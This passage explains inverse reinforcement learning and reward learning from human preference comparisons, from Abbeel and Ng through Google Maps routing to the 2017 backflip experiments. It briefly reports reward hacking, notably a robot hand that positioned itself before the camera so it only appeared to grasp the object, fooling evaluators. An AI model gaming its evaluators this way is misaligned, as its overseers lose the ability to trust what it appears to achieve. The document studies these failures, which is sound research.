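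For the toll, the margin is $t - 5$ and the penalty is $\lambda t$, so the rules maximise $(1 - \lambda)t - 5$. With $\lambda$ below 1, the toll rises to whatever limit the designer set. With $\lambda$ above 1, it drops to five minutes. The commuter's behaviour sets only this lower bound, and the designer's rules determine which of the allowed values is chosen.

### Matching what the driver accumulates

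In 2004, Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn the task without settling which reward is right. They wrote the driver's reward, a weighted sum of known features, as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car on a motorway, the features might record which lane it is in and how close the nearest car is. A policy's feature totals are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

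The expected return of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so an agent that accumulates the same totals as the driver has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and the two sets of totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

The algorithm looks for such a match as follows.

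1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a designer can inspect the collection and pick a policy. Alternatively, the agent can choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the driver's. The weights from the last round may differ from the driver's, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't depend on recovering the driver's weights.

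The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator where the car travels at 56 miles an hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, and sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For the "nice" style, which avoided collisions, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08. For the "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible, it gave them +0.23, and the learned policy hit cars too. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.01 and being in the middle lane 0.81, which is consistent with a driver who doesn't care about crashing. Because IRL infers the objective behind the demonstrations, it will learn a bad objective if the demonstrator is pursuing one.

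An alternative to inferring rewards is to copy the driver's actions directly, which is called behaviour cloning. Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches in a large grid with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 blocks. Their copying program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The copying program needed far more because it had nothing to copy on squares the expert had not visited.

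### Drivers who sometimes take the other route

Real commuters don't all take the same route. Suppose 80% take B and 20% pay the toll. If they all choose optimally and share one reward, the two routes must be equally good, so $t = 5$ minutes. Under the same assumptions, $t$ would also be five minutes if 99% took B, or 1%, so the exact proportions don't affect the estimate.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature totals match, and used it to choose a probability for every possible route. Many sets of probabilities match the totals. Ziebart and colleagues took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that favours no route beyond what the totals require. If $f_\zeta$ lists the features along route $\zeta$, such as its minutes and tolls, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, the result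 is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}).$$

This is the noisily rational choice model applied to whole routes, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. The best $\theta$ is the one that makes the observed trips most probable. To find it, the algorithm climbs the gradient of the average log-likelihood,

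$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average feature list of the real trips. Each weight moves according to the difference between what drivers did and what the model expects them to do.

If $\beta = 1$ and the algorithm starts by treating the toll as equivalent to zero minutes of driving, the model predicts that 99% of commuters will take the faster toll road, but only 20% do. The gradient for the toll is 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79, so the algorithm lowers the toll's reward. When the toll is equivalent to five minutes, the model predicts 50% and the gradient is −0.30. At about 6.4 minutes, the prediction matches the observed 20% and the algorithm stops.

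A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the sums one road at a time. The algorithm works backwards from the destination, computing $Z_s$ for each road, the sum of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all routes from that road to the destination. The probability that the driver takes a particular turn is the share of $Z_s$ that comes from routes beginning with that turn. A second pass, forwards from the origin, gives the expected number of times a driver uses each road. The sum includes routes that circle a block fifty times, so it stays finite only if the rewards for roads are negative enough that long detours add almost nothing.

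Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. A model that always picks the fastest route matched at least 90% of the driver's route, by distance, on 43% of these trips. The maximum-entropy model did so on 53%, compared with 47% and 51% for two earlier IRL methods. Its learned weights included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

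### What a toll is worth

The figure of 6.4 minutes depends on $\beta$. Under noisily rational choice, the odds of taking B are $\exp(\beta(t - 5))$. Since 80% against 20% is odds of 4 to 1,

$$t = 5 + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}.$$

The toll counts as 6.4 minutes with $\beta = 1$, 7.8 minutes with $\beta = 0.5$, and 18.9 minutes with $\beta = 0.1$. As with the coffee and tea, we cannot tell from the choices alone which $\beta$ is right, so the inferred number of minutes depends on how rational the observer assumes drivers are.

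The observer might also be wrong to think the 20% are making mistakes. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose their best route, and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. Perhaps one commuter in five has an employer who pays the toll. The paper shows that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this approach, so careless drivers with a shared preference and careful drivers with different preferences can produce identical predictions. The distinction may not matter to someone planning a toll road, but it does matter for an app that advises individual drivers. If the app treats the toll as equivalent to 6.4 minutes of driving, it will send the commuter whose employer pays down the slow road every morning. Observing repeated trips by the same person would help tell the two explanations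 apart, since a careless driver switches between routes and a reimbursed one keeps taking the toll road.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to the world's roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, which they believe is the largest published real-world study of IRL. Their road network had about 200 million states, each a segment of road. The demonstrations were trips that people had made while using the app's navigation, with identities removed. Barnes and colleagues excluded trips that contained loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long, then trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million from different dates within the same two weeks.

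The baseline was a reward that Google's engineers had written by hand. It combined predicted travel time with manually tuned penalties for undesirable features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues started from this reward and adjusted it through training. They added a neural network that scores a road by features such as distance, surface and speed limit, and a separate adjustable number for each road. The learned reward had 360 million parameters.

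Copying drivers' turns would have been impractical at this scale. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of turns needs an entry for each pair of road and destination, or about $4 \times 10^{16}$ entries. A reward needs only one set of entries for the whole map, which serves every destination. Google can therefore score every road in advance, store the scores, and use an ordinary graph search to find the best route for each request. Barnes and colleagues also note that the errors of a system that copies turns can grow with the square of the length of the task, because one wrong turn takes it to a street where it has fewer examples to copy.

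Training was the hard part, because IRL has to work out what drivers would do under the current reward before each adjustment. Maximum-entropy IRL does this for all possible routes, which is slow. Considering only the best route is quick but handles noisy behaviour badly. The team's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, treats the driver as choosing noisily among all routes for the next $H$ road segments and assumes they follow the best route after that. Setting $H$ to infinity gives a version of maximum-entropy IRL, and setting it to 0 gives an older method that considers only best routes. The most accurate setting was $H = 10$, which also trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, carefully for the next few turns and only roughly after that.

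A route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. For car trips worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of the time, the hand-written reward's route 42.8% and the learned reward's route 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-written reward. Learning helped more for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where engineers' hand-written penalties had not improved on the fastest route at all. The learned reward raised the match rate for these trips from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%, though this could be tested in only nine metropolitan areas.

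The results for cars in the nine areas show where the gain came from:

| Reward | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% |
| Learned, one number for each road | 49.3% |
| Learned, neural network and one number for each road | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the reward differ from road to road. The choice between probabilistic IRL algorithms mattered much less. With the richest reward model, the three that Barnes and colleagues tried had results within half a percentage point of one another.

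Some of those differences correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so the app sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, since the gate is almost never closed, and training raised the road's reward until the app recommended it. The new route is better, but it is odd to call the higher reward a preference, since it made up for an error in the model of the world. Training could not correct that model directly because it could change only the reward.

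The match rate is an imperfect measure of what drivers want. The trips came from people using navigation, so the app's suggestions probably shaped some of the routes the model later learned from. A driver may also take a poor route out of habit, and matching it exactly still counts as a success for the model. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer. In Google's own account of the work, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes reports improvements in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new routes and others the old, but gives no figures.

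### Rewards that fit the same trips

More data would narrow Google's estimates, but even unlimited trips would leave some questions open. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which questions remain open for several kinds of evidence.

Potential shaping, discussed earlier in the boat race example, is one source of ambiguity. Drivers might, for example, gain three minutes' worth of pleasure each time they cross a river going north and lose the same amount going south. A commuter who lives south of the river and works north of it must cross northwards once more than southwards, whichever route they take. Every route therefore adds the same three minutes' worth of pleasure, so we cannot tell from the commuter's choices whether the pleasure exists. Doubling every reward is another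 source of ambiguity, because it also leaves the best route unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step is also a form of shaping if the task never ends. On a trip that ends, it can change which route is best, because routes with more steps receive the constant more times. That is why the taxi data could show a penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment.

A noisily rational driver reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, whose choices show only which route is best. The noisy driver often chooses a slightly worse route but hardly ever a terrible one, so the frequency of each choice also shows how much better the best route is than the others. If $\beta$ is known, these frequencies fix the scale of the reward, and Skalse and colleagues proved that only shaping and one other kind of change to the reward remain undetectable.

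Two rewards that lead to the same choices in one set of conditions can lead to different choices in another. Suppose snow closes a mountain road half the time. The reward for setting off along it might be −10 if the road is open and −50 if it is closed, or it might be −30 in either case. Both average −30, so drivers with either reward make the same choices. If a new snowplough then cuts closures to one day in ten, the averages become −14 and −30, and the two kinds of driver may want different routes. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any average rewards one chooses for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and produces those averages in the new conditions. The result requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action, as they do here. It weakens the usual argument that a learned reward, unlike a copied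 policy, still applies after the surroundings change.

The ambiguity is often harmless. Shaping and scaling don't change how policies rank, so an agent can optimise any of the possible rewards and behave the same way. Google needs good routes on the present road network, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether its reward includes a hidden term that favours the north bank.

Varied conditions also narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to resolve the ambiguity for noisily rational behaviour by observing people with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. In the toll example, suppose roadworks lengthen route B to 30 minutes. If $\beta = 1$ and the toll is equivalent to 6.4 minutes of travel, only 3% of commuters should take B. If $\beta =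 0.5$ and the toll is equivalent to 7.8 minutes, 25% should. A week of data from the roadworks would distinguish these two explanations, which a year of ordinary commuting could not do, as long as drivers choose as carefully during the roadworks as before.

### Preferences or mistakes

That last condition is an assumption about how people turn preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

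A commuter who always takes the free road may dislike tolls and plan well, or may want nothing at all and take that road from habit. They might even love tolls and delays but plan so badly that they always choose the route they like least. Each of these explanations predicts every trip. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would turn that reward into that behaviour. Watching the commuter in new conditions doesn't help, since each explanation can account for the new choices too.

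Scientists often deal with such excess by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They found that it points the wrong way. Anyone who has a program for the true planner and reward can produce the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a little more code. Anyone who has the policy can, with a little more code again, turn it into the planner $p_\pi$ that always outputs that policy, and pair it with a reward of zero. If each step adds at most $c$ to the length, then

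$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c.$$

The "habit and no preferences" explanation is therefore always among the simplest. The "loves tolls and plans backwards" explanation is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because it only flips the sign of the reward and has the planner flip it back.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is likely to be much longer than the shortest one, because a full account of the planner has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

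The result weakened the hope of using IRL to align AI with human values, which *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* dates to the early to mid 2010s. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to infer those values, but they did not show that the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone. An engineer can build such assumptions into a system, and can rule out the possibility that a commuter loves delays without having to prove it false.

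Inference is difficult when reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions. If someone drives fifteen minutes out of their way to avoid a one-dollar toll, they may hate tolls on principle, or they may not have considered what their time is worth. A route planner that aims to match behaviour can suggest the detour either way, but an assistant meant to act in the driver's interest has to decide which explanation is right.

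Most IRL algorithms assume one of three things about people: that they choose optimally, that they choose noisily according to the value of each action, or that they behave as maximum-entropy IRL assumes. All three are far simpler than real human behaviour, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong an assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. It treats two rewards as equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order. Its central result is that a wrong model of behaviour leads to a reward equivalent to the true one only if people act exactly as the model would predict for some equivalent reward.

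A wrong $\beta$ can pass this test. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 0.5 and the toll is worth 7.8 minutes, but the algorithm assumes $\beta = 1$. If it can adjust the weights on both minutes and tolls, and has trips with many different time gaps, it will halve both weights, and the toll will still be worth 7.8 minutes. In the two-route example, the value of a minute was fixed beforehand, so the whole error fell on the estimate of the toll. Rescaling also can't correct the error if drivers plan carefully near home and carelessly in strange cities, because no single $\beta$ describes both. The algorithm may then interpret choices made in confusion as preferences.

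*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. Google Maps's success is consistent with this finding, because Google tested its reward by predicting more trips on the same roads in the same fortnight. A reward can pass that test and still misrepresent what drivers would want if the roads or the prices changed.

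It can also help to ask people to compare two routes, or to let them choose a route in order to teach the agent. Another remedy is to watch people whose goal is known and learn how their choices depart from their preferences. Suppose a delivery firm pays its couriers' tolls and rewards them only for speed. Route A is five minutes faster, so a perfectly reliable courier would always take it. If 10% take B, the odds of choosing correctly are 9 to 1, which gives $5\beta = \ln 9$ and $\beta \approx 0.44$. Applying that value to the ordinary commuters makes the toll worth about 8.2 minutes. This estimate uses data about human error instead of a guess, but it still assumes that commuters and couriers are equally careful. If commuters know their two routes better than couriers do, 8.2 minutes is too high.

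## Rewards learned from comparisons: a simulated backflip

Google could learn a reward from drivers' routes because drivers know how to drive. Many other tasks are ones nobody can demonstrate, but almost anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from such judgements alone. Their best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

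To demonstrate the flip, a person would have to control the force at each of Hopper's joints many times a second, in a body nothing like their own. Writing a reward for it is possible but awkward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers spent two hours on one and arrived at

$$\text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3 \cdot \text{height} + 0.1 \cdot \text{joint effort} + 0.05 \cdot \text{backward speed}).$$

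A robot trained on this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. The formula rewards spinning fast and high, and has no term for a clean landing. Someone watching a video can see a bad landing without having to decide how much to penalize it relative to height.

Other researchers had already trained agents from people's rankings. Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole attempts at small tasks and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues used short clips, but a program simulated the person's answers. Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and showed real people clips of one to two seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much of people's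 time.

### The training loop

The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". Each comparison takes three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. As the agent changes, the person compares clips of its new behaviour. For the backflip, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience during the hour the person spent comparing clips.

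Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used their average as the reward. To choose the next questions, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs for which the three models' predictions of the winner differed most.

The researchers also removed clues that could have revealed the task. In the standard version of the Hopper task, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the goal even if it never sees a reward. They took out these endings and blacked out the score in Atari games.

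### From choices to rewards

Christiano and colleagues connected rewards to choices by assuming noisily rational choice, with its exponentials of value. With only two options, and with the value of a clip taken to be the sum of the rewards in it, the probability of choosing the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted totals. The factor $\beta$ disappears because the network can make its rewards larger or smaller to compensate. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and chess players use a close relative of it in Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

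If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73$, a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the totals.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

$$-\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

summed over all the comparisons so far. Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_2 = 1 - \mu_1$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The pressure to change the totals equals the probability that the model gave to the other answer, so the surprising choice pushes on them with a force of 0.73 and the expected one with 0.27.

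The person judges a clip as a whole, but the network has to assign a reward to each moment in it. It can learn to do this because similar moments appear in many otherwise different clips. If the person keeps rejecting clips with a hard landing, whatever else happens in them, the network best predicts those choices by giving hard landings a low reward.

People also press the wrong key. Under the basic formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows, so one slip on an obvious pair would have a large effect. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

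### Robots and Atari games

Nobody has a true reward function for a good backflip, so Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it to grade the result. They also used it to simulate a rater who always preferred the clip with more reward.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On the four-legged Ant, human feedback was clearly better than simulated feedback. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the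 robot stood upright, which helped it learn more than the small bonus for staying upright in the written reward did.

Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. They learned Seaquest and Q\*bert more slowly, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 comparisons per game from real people, the results were usually similar to those from simulated comparisons or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than the same algorithm trained on the score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with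 human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

People could also redefine the task. An Enduro agent learned to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800.

The contractors who gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks were told what the goals were. For Hopper, their instructions were to judge clips first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, they were to rate being near the target for a while and then far from it as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This implies that twice the distance is more than twice as bad, so the instructions described part of the reward function's shape. These experiments therefore show that people can convey a known objective by comparing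 clips. The backflip is better evidence that they can convey one they have not written down, though the researchers compared those clips themselves.

### Two ways the learned reward failed

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. The reward model was trained only on clips of clumsy early behaviour, but it had to score a policy that moved further and further from that behaviour. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Untrained agents constantly miss the ball and seldom score, so the early clips probably contained much more information about losing points than about winning them. The learned reward was an incomplete proxy like those that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, and the remedy matches theirs. If people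 keep comparing new clips, someone will see a long rally next to a winning shot and choose the winning shot.

In the other failure, OpenAI reports, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly predicted that they would. More comparisons of clips from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers had to notice the problem before they could fix it, which they did by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

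### What a comparison reveals and a demonstration does not

The Bradley–Terry formula and Ziebart's model of taxi routes apply the same rule to different sets of options. A taxi driver chooses one route out of every route in the city, while a rater chooses one clip out of two. A demonstration can therefore carry far more information than a comparison. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison provides at most one bit, so the backflip was learned from at most about 900 bits of human feedback.

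A demonstration also shows the agent how to succeed, whereas a rater can only judge what the agent has already done. Comparisons therefore cannot teach an agent to succeed if it never does anything that resembles success. Hopper could learn to flip because some of its early movements rotated it backwards a little more than others.

Demonstrations show only what the demonstrator would do. A careful driver avoids both clipping a kerb and stopping in a junction, so their driving doesn't show which is worse, but a rater can rank the two. Demonstrations also mix up preference and skill, since a clumsy landing might be intended or might be the best the person could manage. A rater doesn't need the skill, so the agent can end up performing better than any available teacher. In a comparison, the rater's options are also known exactly, whereas a model learning from a taxi route has to assume that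 the driver considered the alternatives.

Demonstrations and comparisons work well together. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues trained an Atari agent first on human demonstrations and then on comparisons, counting every human clip as better than the agent's own.

### Do people add up the rewards?

Adding up the reward in a clip ignores the situation at the end of the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends before the car hits the wall. In the other, the car swerves away and scrapes its side. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

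Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in them fall short of the best available. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect after taking action $a$ there, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in totals. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both totals are −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, the robot has used two steps and is now seven from the goal, so the best total it can still reach is −9 instead of −5, a regret of 4. The regret formula predicts that 98%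 of people will choose the first clip.

The summed-reward formula can also fail to identify the best policy in tasks that end. If the robot earned 1 point per step instead of losing 1, every comparison between clips of equal length would have the same result, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes do not.

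To find out how people actually judge, the researchers recruited workers online to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van lost a dollar or two per move, earned 50 dollars at its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After learning these values by playing, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Once they removed people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 workers.

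| Model of how people choose | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. When data was scarce, with between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to a near-optimal driving policy for the van more often. With 181 or more, both formulas always did. That result slightly overstates how well summed reward works, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

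In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the summed-reward formula worked so well in 2017. If people judge by regret but the network is trained as if they add up rewards, it learns the advantage of each action, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The advantage is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for the rest, so an agent that uses it as a reward will still choose the best action every time. It equals the original reward plus potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. In practice the network only approximates the advantage. If its errors make the learned values along some circular path add up to more than zero, the agent may go round that path indefinitely, like the boat in CoastRunners.

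*SP3O* (2026) questions whether people can judge regret at all, since they would need to know the best possible play. It proposes an intermediate formula that accounts for what a clip leads to without assuming that raters know how good each action is. The delivery game partly tested this objection, because its designers made bad moves easy to spot and the best moves hard to find, and regret still fitted better. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret account to chatbots.

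The answer may also depend on what people are asked. Christiano's raters were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which steers them towards judging by summed reward and away from considering the approaching wall. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested such influences directly. When people saw each clip's regret or total reward, or were trained to judge by one of them, their answers followed that standard closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in some settings but not others. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, those trained on one of the two standards no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired. A designer can therefore influence raters to judge by a chosen formula, as well as choose a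 formula that fits how they already judge, but a model trained on their answers also depends on how the designer put the question.

Both formulas assume that people notice everything relevant. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) drops this assumption and gives each feature of a clip its own $\beta$ for each question. If a rater was watching the robot's speed and ignored its distance from a vase, the $\beta$ for that distance is 0, and the answer doesn't count as evidence that the rater is indifferent to vases.

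### Choosing which clips to compare

Picking the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees is a crude rule, and Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. For example, if two clips are nearly identical, one network might give the first a 51% chance of winning and another 49%. The networks predict different winners, but the person's answer will be nearly random and provide almost no useful training information.

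A better rule is to choose the question with the greatest expected information gain,

$$H(y) - E_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer $y$, measured in bits. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the person's reward parameters $\theta$. If one plausible reward gives the first clip a 95% chance of being preferred and an equally plausible one gives it 5%, the expected information gain is 0.71 bits. For the 51% and 49% pair, it is less than a thousandth of a bit. Zhou and Biyik compared selection rules across five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five.

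An informative question can still waste time if the answer would not change what the agent does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that fetches food and has time for only four steps. It doesn't know how much its owner likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

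Their algorithm draws several reward functions from the agent's current belief and trains a policy for each. It finds the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain, then chooses the question whose answer reveals most about that difference. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to learn to move down a corridor and stop at a goal from only 20 questions, each answered with a rating of a single clip rather than a comparison. The algorithm's policy fell 2.4 points short of the best, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to learn the whole reward.

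The gains were less consistent with comparisons on the standard robot tasks. The method did better than random questions on average but worse on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, and it took about 80 hours of computing instead of 20. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward learned this way may not carry over to other environments. If the walls move and the pear comes within reach, the robot will not have learned how much the pear is worth. Saving questions this way gives up some of the advantage a learned reward is supposed to have over a copied policy.

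### How few comparisons are enough

Comparisons were already cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. But the owner of a household robot will not make 5,000 comparisons, and recent work has greatly reduced the number needed.

Zhou and Biyik used 60 comparisons per task on 12 simulated tasks, such as walking and twirling a pen. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the true reward. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed only ten comparisons in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a neural network already trained on a large collection of videos of people's everyday activities to measure how alike two clips look. If a person preferred clip A to clip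 B, and a new pair C and D resembles A and B in that order, the method labels C as better than D. Ten answers produced labels for thousands of other pairs. On four walking and hopping datasets, the average score with these labels was 92.8, compared with 93.6 for the true reward and 65.3 for the ten answers alone. With five human comparisons and the extra labels, a real robot arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten without the extra labels.

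These numbers are not directly comparable with the 900 for the backflip. Both groups trained their policies on recordings that already contained fairly good behaviour, so the reward only had to pick out the better parts, whereas Hopper had to discover the flip. The size of the problem also matters. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reducing the error to 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions and 563 with questions chosen for information gain. That saving shrank as the number of reward dimensions increased, and eventually information gain needed more comparisons than random choice.

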